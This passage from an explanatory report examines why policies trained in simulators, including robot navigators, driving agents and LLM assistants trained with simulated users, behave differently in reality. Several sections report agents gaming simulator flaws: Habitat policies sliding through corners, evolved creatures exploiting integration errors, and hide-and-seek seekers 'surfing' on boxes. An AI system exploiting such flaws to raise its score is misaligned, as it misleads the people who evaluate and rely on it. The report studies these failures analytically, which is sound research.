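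Let $V_{\text{real}}(s)$ and $V_{\text{sim}}(s)$ be the returns that one policy can expect from state $s$. Each equals the reward now plus the discounted value of the next state, $s'$:

$$V_{\text{real}}(s) = R(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[V_{\text{real}}(s')], \qquad V_{\text{sim}}(s) = R(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{sim}}[V_{\text{sim}}(s')].$$

Subtracting one from the other cancels the reward. Adding and subtracting $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{sim}}[V_{\text{real}}(s')]$ then gives

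$$V_{\text{real}}(s) - V_{\text{sim}}(s) = \gamma\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[V_{\text{real}}(s')] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{sim}}[V_{\text{real}}(s')]\big) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{sim}}[V_{\text{real}}(s') - V_{\text{sim}}(s')].$$

The expression in large brackets averages the same quantity under two sets of probabilities. They disagree about a share $e$ of the probability at most, and no value exceeds $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the two averages differ by at most $e/(1-\gamma)$. The final term passes on whatever error there is at the next state. If $\Delta$ is the largest error at any state, then

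$$\Delta \le \frac{\gamma e}{1-\gamma} + \gamma\Delta, \qquad\text{and so}\qquad \Delta \le \frac{\gamma e}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, returns run from 0 to 100. An error of $e = 0.001$ per step gives a bound of 9.9, which is informative. An error of 0.01 gives 99, so if a simulator is off by 1% at each step, the lemma doesn't rule out an error in the return of almost the full range.

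Some of this is slack in the proof. The argument lets the two environments drift apart by another $e$ at every step, which eventually adds up to more than all the probability there is. Lobel and Parr instead track how much of the probability the two environments still share, which is at least $(1-e)^t$ after $t$ steps. This gives

$$\Delta \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-e)},$$

or 9.0 and 49.7 for the same two errors. Nobody can improve on this from $e$ alone, because one case reaches the bound exactly. In it, the real robot earns a reward of 1 at every step, while the simulated one has a chance $e$ at each step of falling into a state where it earns nothing ever again. The loss from training in simulation can be up to twice the bound, since the simulator can undervalue the best policy and overestimate the trained one.

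For robots the lemma is often weaker still, because total variation doesn't measure how far apart two predictions are. In the earlier carpet example, the simulated and real robots never move the same distance in one step, so $e$ is 1 whether the distances differ by 3 cm or 3 km. That makes the bound useless, yet the policy that checked its position did almost as well in reality as in simulation.

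A more useful version replaces the worst error with an average. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) averages over the states and actions that the policy encounters in the simulator, which doubles the constant. The proof in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) instead adds up the errors along real trajectories. In both cases, a wrong rule about walls counts only in proportion to how often the policy touches them, and training can change that frequency.

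### Cutting corners in Habitat

Kadian and colleagues encountered this problem with the sliding wall. They trained nine policies in 72 scanned buildings. Three used a depth camera, three used a colour camera, and three used depth that another network estimated from colour images. For each type of input, one policy trained with sliding on and motors that moved exactly as commanded, and the other two trained with sliding off and different amounts of motor noise.

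The test site was a lab measuring 6.5 by 10 metres, which no policy had seen in training. The researchers arranged cardboard obstacles in three layouts, scanned each with a 3D camera in about ten minutes, and loaded the scans into Habitat. Each policy then made the same five trips through each layout three times, both on LoCoBot and in simulation. The scans had to be good, because deleting 5% of the triangles that made up the simulated surfaces lowered the agreement between simulation and reality by 23%.

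Kadian and colleagues began with roughly the settings of the 2019 Habitat Challenge, a competition held entirely in simulation. In the simulated replica, eight of the nine policies succeeded almost every time, but on the robot their success rates varied widely. The correlation between simulated and real results, which they named SRCC, is 1 when real results rise in a straight line with simulated ones. For success rates it was only 0.18. For a score that also rewards short routes it was 0.603, and by that score nine of the 36 pairs of policies ranked in the opposite order in reality.

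The sliding rule was one cause. Habitat recorded each step along a wall as a straight line from its start to its end. A step that slid around a corner was recorded as if the robot had passed through it, so some recorded routes were shorter than the shortest possible route.

Kadian and colleagues found that sliding was on by default in MINOS and DeepMind Lab as well as Habitat, and they list Gibson and AI2-THOR as sharing the behaviour.

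The researchers then searched for better test settings, with sliding on or off and eleven levels of motor noise. The best combination, no sliding and no noise, raised the correlation for success from 0.18 to 0.844 and the correlation for the combined score to 0.875, and it cut the number of swapped pairs to five. They took the absence of noise as a sign that their noise model didn't match the real motors. The retuning changed only the simulator used for testing, so it improved the forecasts but not the policies.

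Both correlations are uncertain because each is based on only nine policies. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval around 0.18 runs from about −0.55 to 0.75, and the one around 0.844 from about 0.41 to 0.97. The higher figure is also the best of 22 settings, chosen on the same data, so the selection argument applies to it too. When nearly every policy scores close to 1 in simulation, the scores vary little, which makes any correlation with them less reliable.

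In the replica with sliding on, the three policies trained with sliding averaged 0.77 on the combined score, but on the robot they averaged 0.61. The six policies trained without it averaged 0.63 in the replica and 0.55 on the robot. The replica therefore overestimated the score by about twice as much for the policies that had been able to learn the shortcut.

On average, the three policies trained with sliding did slightly better on the robot than the other six, although Kadian and colleagues write that policies which exploit sliding "fail disastrously in the real world". With the colour camera, the policy trained with sliding scored 0.61, against 0.33 and 0.44 for the two trained without it. Those two also trained with a noise model that was probably wrong, so the experiment can't separate the effect of sliding from the effect of noise. It is good evidence that sliding corrupts simulation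 scores, but much weaker evidence that training with sliding makes policies perform worse on a real robot.

### What became of the sliding rule

The organisers of the next Habitat competition switched sliding off, as *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) records. Policies that had depended on it then struggled. In a 2022 contest that also forbade sliding, robots had to follow spoken-style directions through simulated buildings. According to the winners' report, *1st Place Solutions for RxR-Habitat Vision-and-Language Navigation Competition (CVPR 2022)* (2022), most existing agents for this kind of task couldn't detect a collision or get free after one. The winners added a hand-written routine that compares consecutive camera images. If the images hardly differ, the routine treats the robot as stuck and tries a few preset directions until one works.

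The sliding rule is nevertheless still in use. *Successful but Unsafe* (2026) tested agents that follow written directions under two rules, one that lets them slide on contact and one that stops them. The success rate of one agent, OmniNav, fell from 67.5% to 31.4% when it could no longer slide. Across agents, 44% to 91% of the successes that had involved contact turned into failures. So did 11% to 42% of the successes without contact, so recorded collisions don't explain the whole drop. The agent with the highest success rate also had the largest share of successes that involved contact. All these tests were in simulation, and a real robot that touches a wall lightly may do better than one that has to stop on contact.

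Builders of new simulators still choose to let agents slide along obstacles. *Image2Sim* (2026), which uses a neural network to generate navigation environments, does this and calls it physically plausible. That may be reasonable for a robot with a smooth round body and no bump sensors, but LoCoBot's sensors stop it when it hits a wall, even if it could physically slide. Whether sliding is realistic therefore depends partly on the robot.

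Robots can also do worse in the real world than in simulation without having learned an exploit. In *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2*, Chua, Scicluna and Paul (2026) tested a method for finding household and office objects on Spot, a four-legged robot. The method needs no training on the task itself, so it had little opportunity to learn the quirks of the Habitat simulator. It succeeded in 45.5% of 66 real trials, against 53.9% in simulation. Glass walls were among the likely causes, as the robot failed to detect them and twice tried to walk through them. The two success rates are only loosely comparable because the buildings and target objects differed between the tests.

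### Falling creatures and surfing seekers

Researchers had seen similar behaviour in work that never left the computer. In 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of blocks and scored them on their average speed over ten simulated seconds. He had hoped they would walk, but evolution produced tall, rigid towers that fell over, some of them somersaulting at the end to gain more distance. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of such anecdotes, correctly attributes this to a badly chosen score, though people often cite the creatures as exploiting bad physics. A perfect simulator would not have prevented it, because a real tower would fall over too. Sims fixed it by letting creatures topple before he started measuring.

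Sims's simulator used a simple Euler method, and some of his swimming creatures evolved to exploit its integration errors. They twitched small body parts very fast, which made the errors build up and add energy that drove them through the water. Cheney and colleagues later evolved soft robots in a simulator that took longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells. At the resulting long time step, their undersides sank into the ground between collision checks, and the force that pushed them back out sent them vibrating across the floor.

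*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes simulated hide-and-seek games in which hiders built shelters from boxes and seekers learned to climb in using ramps. The hiders responded by locking the ramps at the edge of the arena, and the researchers expected the game to stop developing there. After 380 million rounds, however, the seekers began to bring a box to a locked ramp, use the ramp to climb onto the box, and ride the box to the shelter. This worked because agents could push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground, and any box they gripped moved with them. The rule had made no visible difference until then, so a simulator that seems sound after 100 million rounds of training may still contain a quirk that agents will exploit later.

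### Harmless, exploited or avoided

A quirk is harmless if the policy never encounters it, or if feedback corrects for it, as on the carpet. Otherwise, its effect depends on the direction of the error. If the simulator makes a behaviour look better than it is, training favours that behaviour and the policy learns to exploit the quirk. If the behaviour looks worse than it is, the policy learns to avoid it and becomes overly cautious.

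A policy can exploit a simulator's errors while appearing to behave normally. Simulators often underestimate friction, according to *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, and a policy can then learn motor commands that are too weak to get the real robot moving. More detailed physics doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Rethinking Sim2Real*, Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022) got poor results from added detail, which they partly blame on overfitting to inaccurate simulated physics.

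A wrong friction value can cause either problem. In the braking example from the start of the report, the simulated friction is too high and the policy hits the wall. If the simulated and real values were swapped, the policy would allow 10.2 cm to stop when it needed only 6.4 cm. It would never crash, but it might take a long detour to avoid a tight passage that the real robot could manage. An unstable low-level controller in the simulator can teach similar caution by making ordinary movements seem dangerous.

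Timidity is hard to notice because the policy does in reality exactly what it did in simulation. Take the mug whose handle disappears inside its convex hull. Suppose that a real robot hand could lift the mug by the handle 95% of the time, and by the body 80% of the time. In the simulator, the handle grasp never works and the body grasp works 80% of the time, so training settles on the body. The performance gap is zero. The loss is 15 percentage points, and it comes from the undervaluation:

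$$0.95 - 0.80 = (0.95 - 0) + (0 - 0.80) + (0.80 - 0.80) = 0.15.$$

Recording the real robot at work doesn't help, because it never tries the handle. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) analyses the same difficulty in retail, where a shop uses a simulator of demand to decide how much to order. If the shop sells out, it doesn't learn whether customers would have bought more. Suppose demand drifts in a way that only a larger order would reveal. Parikh and colleagues prove that the loss then grows with the square of time, even if the shop keeps updating its simulator from its own sales, because the missed profit grows each period.

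The only way to find out whether the simulator is wrong is to try an action that does badly in it, which loses money if the simulator was right. In Parikh and colleagues' simulated fleet of vending machines, no strategy gained more than a few percent when stocking mistakes were cheap. When mistakes were expensive, experimenting on a sample of machines usually worked best if demand had changed at many machines, while updating from ordinary sales worked better if it had changed at only a few.

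## What do simulated drivers, partners and users get wrong?

The shop's demand simulator models people only by how many of them buy. Many training environments need a fuller model, because the policy has to share a road with other drivers, work beside a partner or answer a customer. In the notation from the start of the report, these people are part of the transition rule, because their responses help determine what happens after an action. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot's user in these terms. A simulator that gets people wrong therefore has the wrong dynamics, even if its physics is perfect.

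Engineers simulate people with fixed scripts, replayed recordings, formulas, copies of the policy being trained, or language models that play a role. Each method makes the simulated person regular in some way that real people aren't, and a policy can learn to depend on that regularity.

### Scripts and recordings

Fetch Robotics, which made warehouse robots, tested a picking robot in a simulation where workers always went to the nearest robot. Real workers didn't always do this, and the small mismatch had a very large effect on how well the company's algorithms performed, according to Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs*.

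Suppose two robots are waiting 5 m and 8 m from a worker. In the simulation, the script always sends her to the nearer one, so the software can immediately assign the other robot to a different job. If a real worker prefers the farther robot because it is on the way to her next shelf, she arrives to find it leaving. A policy trained on scripted people learns to rely on exact predictions of what they will do, so it leaves no margin for error.

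Replaying recordings of real people avoids invented behaviour, but a recording can't react to the policy. If a recorded car is travelling at 20 m/s and the policy merges 10 m ahead of it at 18 m/s, the recorded car hits it five seconds later. A real driver would probably have slowed down. Merging therefore looks more dangerous in simulation than it is on the road, so the policy learns to wait for a huge gap, which may never come in busy traffic. It misses merges that could work in reality, just as the simulated hand could never grasp the mug handle.

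Replay can also make a manoeuvre look too safe. Suppose a human driver in the recording signalled and pulled out, and the car behind slowed to make room. If engineers replace that driver with the policy, the car behind slows at the same moment whether or not the policy signals, so training gives the policy no incentive to signal.

In both cases, the policy learns that other people's behaviour doesn't depend on its own. This does little harm while the policy drives much like the recorded person, but the recording becomes less relevant as their driving diverges.

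### A driver with perfect reflexes

Simulated traffic can react if each car follows a formula. A common choice is the Intelligent Driver Model, which physicists developed to study congestion. It sets a car's acceleration from its speed $v$ and the gap $s$ to the car in front:

$$\dot v = a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{\delta}-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^{2}\right], \qquad s^* = s_0 + v\,t_h + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}.$$

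Here $a$ is the maximum acceleration, $v_0$ is the speed the driver would choose on an empty road, and the exponent $\delta$ controls how acceleration decreases near that speed. The driver's desired gap, $s^*$, consists of a minimum distance $s_0$, the distance covered during a time headway $t_h$, and an extra allowance if the car is closing on the one in front at speed $\Delta v$. The constant $b$ is a comfortable rate of braking.

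Now suppose that the policy cuts in 10 m ahead of a simulated car, with both cars travelling at 20 m/s. The simulated driver would like to go at 30 m/s, and has a minimum gap of 2 m, a headway of 1.5 s, a maximum acceleration of 1 m/s² and an exponent of 4. Because the speeds are equal, the allowance for closing is zero, and the desired gap is

$$s^* = 2 + 20 \times 1.5 = 32 \text{ m}.$$

The acceleration is then

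$$\dot v = 1 - \left(\frac{20}{30}\right)^4 - \left(\frac{32}{10}\right)^2 \approx 1 - 0.20 - 10.24 \approx -9.4 \text{ m/s}^2.$$

The follower always brakes at the next tick, at nearly 1 g, which is about as hard as a car can brake on a dry road. A real driver might just lift off the accelerator and let the gap grow, since the cars are travelling at the same speed.

A policy trained in this traffic can learn that cutting in is safe because the other car always makes room. Suppose it cuts in and immediately brakes at 4 m/s² for a queue. The simulated follower is already braking harder than that, so the gap widens. A human who took 1.5 s to react would by then be 5.5 m behind and closing at 6 m/s, and would need to brake at 7.3 m/s² to avoid a collision. A human who looked away for 2.3 s would hit the policy's car before looking back. Cutting in saves time, so training will favour it, by the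 selection argument in the previous section.

When the speeds are unequal, the formula can give an impossible braking rate. If the policy cuts in at 15 m/s instead of 20 and $b$ is 1.5 m/s², the formula has the follower brake at 52 m/s², over five times gravity. A simulator without a limit on braking would make even this cut-in look safe.

Some of this is parametric error. With a headway of 0.5 s instead of 1.5 s, the follower in the equal-speed case brakes at only 0.6 m/s². Engineers can measure how closely people follow one another and give each simulated driver a different headway. But the formula also has a structural error. It includes no reaction time or lapses of attention, so every one of these drivers still responds to the cut-in immediately.

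A neural network trained on recorded driving can also control the surrounding cars. These cars can react to the policy being trained, and their behaviour can vary in ways no one programmed. But ordinary recordings contain few near-crashes and few cars that drive like a half-trained policy, so the network has to extrapolate when the policy does something odd.

### Partners who already know the plan

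In self-play, the simulated person is a copy of the policy being trained, so training needs no human data and the partner improves along with the learner. This works extremely well for board games. DeepMind's AlphaZero became better than any human at Go, chess and shogi by playing millions of games against itself.

It works there because those games are contests. If a strategy does well against the strongest possible opponent, a weaker or stranger opponent can't make it do worse. That guarantee doesn't hold when two players have to cooperate, because each needs to know what the other will do.

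Suppose two cooks meet repeatedly in a narrow corridor and get past each other if both keep right or both keep left. A policy paired with its copy soon settles on one side, say the right, and scores 1 at every meeting. With a human who keeps left half the time, it would collide half the time and average 0.5. Another policy might pause to see which way the other cook is going. If the pause lowers its score by 0.1, this policy scores 0.9 with anybody who picks a side. Self-play still favours the policy that always keeps right, because with a copy, the pause lowers the score and gains nothing.

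Carroll and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, tested how well agents trained with simulated partners work with people. They used a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which players share a cramped kitchen and deliver meals. Agents trained with copies of themselves worked well together but did worse with human partners. Agents trained with a partner modelled on recordings of human players did better with people.

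A common alternative to using human recordings is to train with a varied group of artificial partners, including some that are only half trained, so that no single convention always works. This applies Jakobi's randomisation to simulated people, and it also depends on varying the right things. If every partner in the group moves at full speed, for example, the policy still gets no training with one who stops in a doorway to think.

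### Customers played by language models

Developers of language-model agents usually have a second language model play the customer the agent talks to. The second model receives a description of the customer and a goal, and writes the customer's messages. Suh and colleagues call this the most common approach. It requires no human data, but the model playing the customer, unlike a real customer, has been trained to be a helpful assistant.

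For a long time, hardly anybody checked how much this mattered. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) noted that direct comparisons between simulated and human users in interactive settings were still scarce. Two comparisons from 2026 used τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents on 115 tasks for a shop and 50 for an airline, such as returning an order or booking a flight. The agent can look up and change records in a database, and it has to follow the company's rules. An automatic check then compares the final database with the correct one.

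In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play the customer. Three separate groups worked through all 165 tasks, using the same instructions as the simulated customers. The researchers then ran the tasks with 31 language models as the customer. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout.

It succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. Most of the general-purpose models made its job easier, and with some of them its success rate reached 77.8%. The researchers call this an "easy mode". Simulated customers tend to give all their details at the start, while a real customer may just say that they need help with a return. Zhou and colleagues also counted features of the customers' messages, with these results for GPT-4o:

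| Share of customer messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| are short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| are polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| switch to a different strategy | 8.4% | 19.1% |

To compare simulators, they turned each feature into a score from 0 to 100. If the model's rate is $M$ and the human rate is $H$, the score is

$$\frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}\times 100.$$

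GPT-4o's politeness score is $2 \times 15.3/(15.3+49.0) \times 100$, or about 48. Zhou and colleagues averaged such scores with measures of how well the simulator matched people's success rates and ratings of the agent. The best simulator scored 76.0 overall, compared with 92.7 when they scored the groups of people against each other in the same way.

A simulated customer can apparently sound quite unlike a person and still make the agent's task about as hard as a person would. GPT-4o scored only 31.5 for communication style, against 87.4 for people. But when the researchers sorted the tasks by difficulty and compared success rates at each level, GPT-4o differed from people by 9.6 percentage points, only slightly more than the 8.1 points by which groups of people differed from each other on average.

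Making a simulated user more humanlike in some ways can also make its success rates less accurate. In a small test on 50 tasks, the researchers rewrote GPT-5-mini's prompt so that the model would behave more like the people they had observed. Some features of its behaviour became more human, but the average error in success rates rose from 18 to 29 points.

### Which people?

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) asked whether simulated customers represent some people better than others. They recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 in most groups. They split the US participants into white speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, and divided each into three age groups. Each participant did four of 18 shop tasks with GPT-4o as the agent.

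The tasks were evenly spread over six levels of difficulty. To set the levels, the researchers had run every task five times with GPT-4o also playing the customer, and counted how often the agent succeeded. Their measure of error is the average gap between people and simulator across the levels:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{i} w_i\,\big|\,s_i^{\text{human}} - s_i^{\text{sim}}\,\big|,$$

where $s_i$ is the success rate at level $i$ and $w_i$ is the share of human conversations at that level. ECE stands for expected calibration error.

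The tasks were chosen at simulated success rates of 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100%, so the simulated average was 50% by design. With American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time. The two averages are close because errors in opposite directions offset each other, but the ECE was 15.1 points. On tasks where the agent had always failed with the simulated customer, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded with people 39.0% of the time.

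The selection effect again explains part of this. An agent that can complete a task 20% of the time will still fail all five runs about a third of the time, which puts the task in the 0% level. Scores on such tasks should rise on a second attempt, even with the same simulated customer, and perfect scores should fall for the same reason. The selection effect can't easily explain the drop from 60% to 39%, however, because 60% is not an extreme score.

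It also does not explain the differences between groups, who all did tasks from the same pool. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The ECE was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Among participants aged 55 and over, the success rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though that comparison includes only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English. Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

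So the simulated customers were less accurate stand-ins for the people the agent already served badly. A developer who tuned the agent on simulated customers would be unlikely to notice this disparity and could make it worse.

The results also depend on which model plays the customer. The same agent's success rate across all 115 shop tasks was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer could mistake a difference of this size for an improvement in the agent.

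Both studies share a weakness, because the human users were acting too. They were paid to read about a customer and pretend to be that person, and anyone who skimmed the instructions might ask for the wrong thing. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with human users and 45 with simulated users, and blamed the user alone for 62.2% of the human failures and 40.0% of the simulated ones. Real customers also make mistakes, but they seldom forget what they came for. The true success rate with customers could therefore be higher than either study suggests, but it could also be lower, because real customers have problems that no one wrote out in advance.

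### What happens when an assistant trains on them

These studies examine the use of simulated users for testing, and as with robots, an inflated score doesn't necessarily mean a bad policy. To find out whether simulated users are also poor for training, researchers have to train a policy with them and then test it with people.

Suh and colleagues did this with a small, 3-billion-parameter language model. They trained copies of it by reinforcement learning in conversations of up to five exchanges, changing only the simulated user. One copy trained with a larger model instructed to act like a human. Another trained with the same larger model after the researchers fine-tuned it on messages that real users had sent to ChatGPT's underlying models. Two other language models scored the assistant in each conversation.

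The researchers then asked 283 people to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with help from two assistants side by side, and to choose the better response at each turn. The table shows how often people chose each trained assistant over the untrained one, along with its scores out of 100 with the simulated users.

| Assistant | Score with the role-player | Score with the fine-tuned user | Wins against untrained, with people |
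|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| Trained with the role-player | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned user | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

Practising with the role-player raised the assistant's score with that role-player by 20 points, but people preferred it to the untrained assistant in only 50.6% of choices. The uncertainty range is 46.5% to 54.9%, so the practice may have helped or harmed slightly. The assistant that practised with the fine-tuned user was clearly better than the untrained one. People also preferred it to the assistant trained with the role-player in 57.3% of choices, and it did at least as well with the role-player as that assistant did.

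Suh and colleagues think the role-player is too predictable. It asks tidy, cooperative follow-up questions, so the assistant sees only a narrow range of conversations. The fine-tuned user is vaguer and withholds information. When they tested the assistants with the fine-tuned user, scores fell as conversations went on, and fell fastest for an assistant that had trained with a role-player.

The researchers also tried to improve the role-player. On a benchmark of real user requests, judged by language models, the assistant trained with the basic version won 55.4% of comparisons with the untrained assistant. Starting each conversation with a real user's message raised this to 59.9%, and adding personalities such as an impatient user raised it to 61.3%. Training with the fine-tuned user gave 68.4%. The benchmark somewhat favours the assistant trained this way, because its requests come from the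 same collection as the fine-tuning data, though from different conversations. The trial with people doesn't have this problem.

A bigger model didn't make a significantly better role-player, but more parameters did help the fine-tuned user, and a 32-billion-parameter version raised the win rate to 75.0%. A more capable model may write more fluently without writing more like a user, whereas fine-tuning gives it human behaviour to imitate.

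The experiment's assistants had 3 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models, which may have less to gain from this kind of practice. But the experiment is the most direct evidence here that an assistant can do well in training with a simulated person and still learn nothing that real people value.

### Building less agreeable users

*Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a 2026 survey of text-based world models, describes a progression in simulated users, from cooperative customers with a clear task to vague, emotional ones with their own personalities. The hard part is getting the mixture right, because an agent trained only with furious customers also learns a false pattern of how customers behave.

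Changing the prompt is the easiest way to change the mixture, but the results have been uneven. Seshadri and colleagues found that telling a simulated customer to be less polite reduced the error for some of the worst-represented groups. In Zhou and colleagues' small test, a more elaborate prompt made the overall match worse. One likely reason is that language models overdo such instructions, so a customer who should be a little impatient becomes impatient in every message.

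Training on human conversations is more promising but not enough. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, the agent succeeded less often with each of the four specialised models than with people. The researchers attributed this to the models' trouble following the task instructions rather than to realistic awkwardness. One model sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent.

*Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewards a simulator for replies that a language-model judge finds hard to tell from the real user's, given that user's earlier messages. Most methods instead teach the simulator to reproduce the one reply the user actually gave, although the same user could have replied in many other ways. The new method beat the older ones on chat and Reddit discussions in both language-model and human evaluations. However, it rewards simulated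 users for sounding real, and GPT-4o's results suggest that sounding real and being realistically difficult are partly separate.

*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) aimed for both. The researchers trained a simulated user on human conversations, including some in which people had explained why they sent each message and what they thought of the reply. From these explanations they identified 13 habits that make real users difficult, such as not mentioning how they will judge the answer, changing their criteria partway through and ignoring requests to clarify. They then rewarded the simulated user for showing these habits at plausible moments.

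Agents trained with this simulated user did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. They averaged 29.5, compared with 26.1, across eight environments and nine other simulated users, and scored higher with all nine. Turning the simulated user's private thoughts into coaching notes for the agent raised the average to 31.1. These results show that the agents hadn't merely adapted to one simulated user. However, all nine are language models and could share faults, and the results don't show how the agents would do with people.

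Phan and colleagues also report a larger gap than Zhou and colleagues did. A GPT-5.5 agent succeeds with 63.6% of real users and with 82.4% to 84.4% of users played by leading commercial models. But Zhou and colleagues measured the same 63.6% with GPT-5.2 as the agent. If the human figure comes from that earlier trial, some of the gap may come from comparing an older agent with a newer one.

### Does office work resist simulation?

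Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, thinks this problem will slow the automation of office work. In *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* (November 2026), he says that robots learn to walk in simulation more easily than they learn to use a hammer, and he applies the same reasoning to jobs done on computers.

Lee argues that AI has improved fastest where a training environment can reproduce the real task. A programming language has exact rules, so code that runs in training will run elsewhere. Mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. But almost every office job involves other people and the wider world, which he considers nearly impossible to simulate. He therefore doubts that AI will massively disrupt other professions in 2027 or 2028, though many people expect it to.

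Some of the evidence fits. In Suh and colleagues' study, training with a role-playing model, the standard substitute for a person, produced no measurable improvement with real people. On their benchmark, the choice of simulated user made the biggest difference to creative writing, role play and editing, and no significant difference to maths and coding. Lee would predict roughly this division, but the support is weak because neither kind of training significantly improved numerical accuracy or the correctness of code. The choice of simulated user may not have mattered for maths and coding because the training hardly affected those skills.

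The same experiment is also the best evidence against the strong version of his claim. A model fine-tuned on old chat logs was a crude imitation of a person, but real people still preferred the assistant trained with it. A rough simulation of a person seems to be enough for training an assistant to help with a blog post, as Jakobi's rough simulation of a maze was for training his robot.

These results may not carry over to negotiating a contract or managing a difficult colleague, since none of the studies tested anything similar. Their conversations were short, the participants were strangers to the agent, and nothing anyone said had lasting consequences. Zhou and colleagues warn that their results may not extend even to coding, research or clinical work. A simulated chatbot user can learn from plenty of chat logs, but there are far fewer records of what clients are thinking when they turn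 down an offer.

Lee's explanation also combines two obstacles, simulating people and scoring the work. Lean solves the scoring problem for proofs. The τ-bench check is supposed to do the same for customer service, but in Zhou and colleagues' trial, people disagreed with 70.6% of its fail verdicts, judging those conversations successful. They also judged a third of the conversations it had passed to be failures or only partial successes. Some of this may come from known faults in the benchmark's tasks. A perfect simulated customer still wouldn't help much if training rewarded the wrong conversations. Language models aren't an easy replacement for the check, since GPT-5.1 rated the agent as far more human-like than did the people who had talked to it.

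The share of office work that involves other people also matters. The Irish Times' *Will AI really kill most desk jobs* (2026) cites a study of Norwegian workers that found meetings took up 12% of working hours. If AI did everything else instantly and meetings took as long as they do now, each worker could produce up to $1/0.12$, or about eight times, as much. A profession could therefore change enormously even if its meetings remained impossible to simulate.

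That calculation is generous to AI because it counts meetings but leaves out other contact between people at work, such as phone calls, emails, court hearings and site visits. The Irish Times also suggests that faster output could create more need for coordination. But programmers have clients and colleagues too, and Lee himself says coding agents have revolutionised their work without causing mass unemployment among them. His argument is more convincing as a reason AI won't soon replace whole professions than as a reason it won't transform them.

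## What carries over from commercial video games to cameras and robots?

Commercial games provide much that simulator builders would otherwise have to supply themselves, including whole cities, weather, traffic and millions of human players. Researchers have used images from these games to train systems that recognise what is in a camera image, and recordings of people playing to train policies that act. The stylised physics of game engines matters less for the images, because a car's appearance in a still image doesn't depend on how realistically it brakes.

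### Labelled streets from Grand Theft Auto V

A driving system has to identify which parts of an image are road, car or pedestrian. Semantic segmentation networks assign a class to every pixel, and they are trained on images labelled by hand. Labelling takes about 60 minutes per image for CamVid, a dataset of street scenes, and 90 minutes for Cityscapes, a larger one recorded mostly in Germany. In *Playing for Data*, Richter, Vineet and colleagues (2016) avoided most of this work by taking images from Grand Theft Auto V (GTA V), a crime game set in a fictional version of Los Angeles.

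The researchers had no access to the game's source code, so they inserted software between the game and the graphics card. This software recorded the meshes (shapes), textures (surface images) and shaders (small programs that compute how a surface looks) that the game sent to the card for each frame. The researchers rendered each frame twice, once normally and once with every pixel storing the mesh, texture and shader used to draw it. Neighbouring pixels with the same combination formed a patch, which nearly always belonged to a single type of object.

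A person then clicked on a patch to label it, say as pavement, and the label spread to every patch with that combination in all the other frames. The labelling tool also inferred rules, such as that a certain mesh only occurs on cars, and used them to label patches nobody had clicked on. Labelling 24,966 frames took 49 hours, or seven seconds each. Labelling them with the methods used for CamVid or Cityscapes would have taken at least 12 person-years.

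The usual score for segmentation is intersection over union. For each class, it divides the number of pixels that the network labelled correctly by the number that belong to the class either in truth or according to the network:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|P \cap T|}{|P \cup T|},$$

where $P$ is the set of pixels the network assigns to the class and $T$ is the true set. If a network marks 100 pixels as pedestrian, gets 60 of them right and misses another 20, its score for pedestrians is 60/120, or 50%. The overall score is the average across classes.

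With all 367 real CamVid training images, the network scored 65.0 on real test photographs. Adding the game images raised this to 68.9. With the game images and a third of the real ones, it scored 65.2, so the game images had replaced two-thirds of the hand-labelled photographs. On KITTI, a driving dataset with just 100 labelled training images, adding the game images raised the score from 59.0 to 61.6.

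The whole KITTI gain came from pedestrians. Their score rose from 1.0 to 29.7, which adds 2.6 points to the average over 11 classes, while the other ten classes got slightly worse on balance. The real images apparently contained too few pedestrians to learn from. According to *Better than Average* (2026), pedestrians fill only 0.36% of the pixels in the GTA dataset, but the dataset is so large that this is about 180 million pixels, roughly two and a half times the total number of labelled pixels in KITTI.

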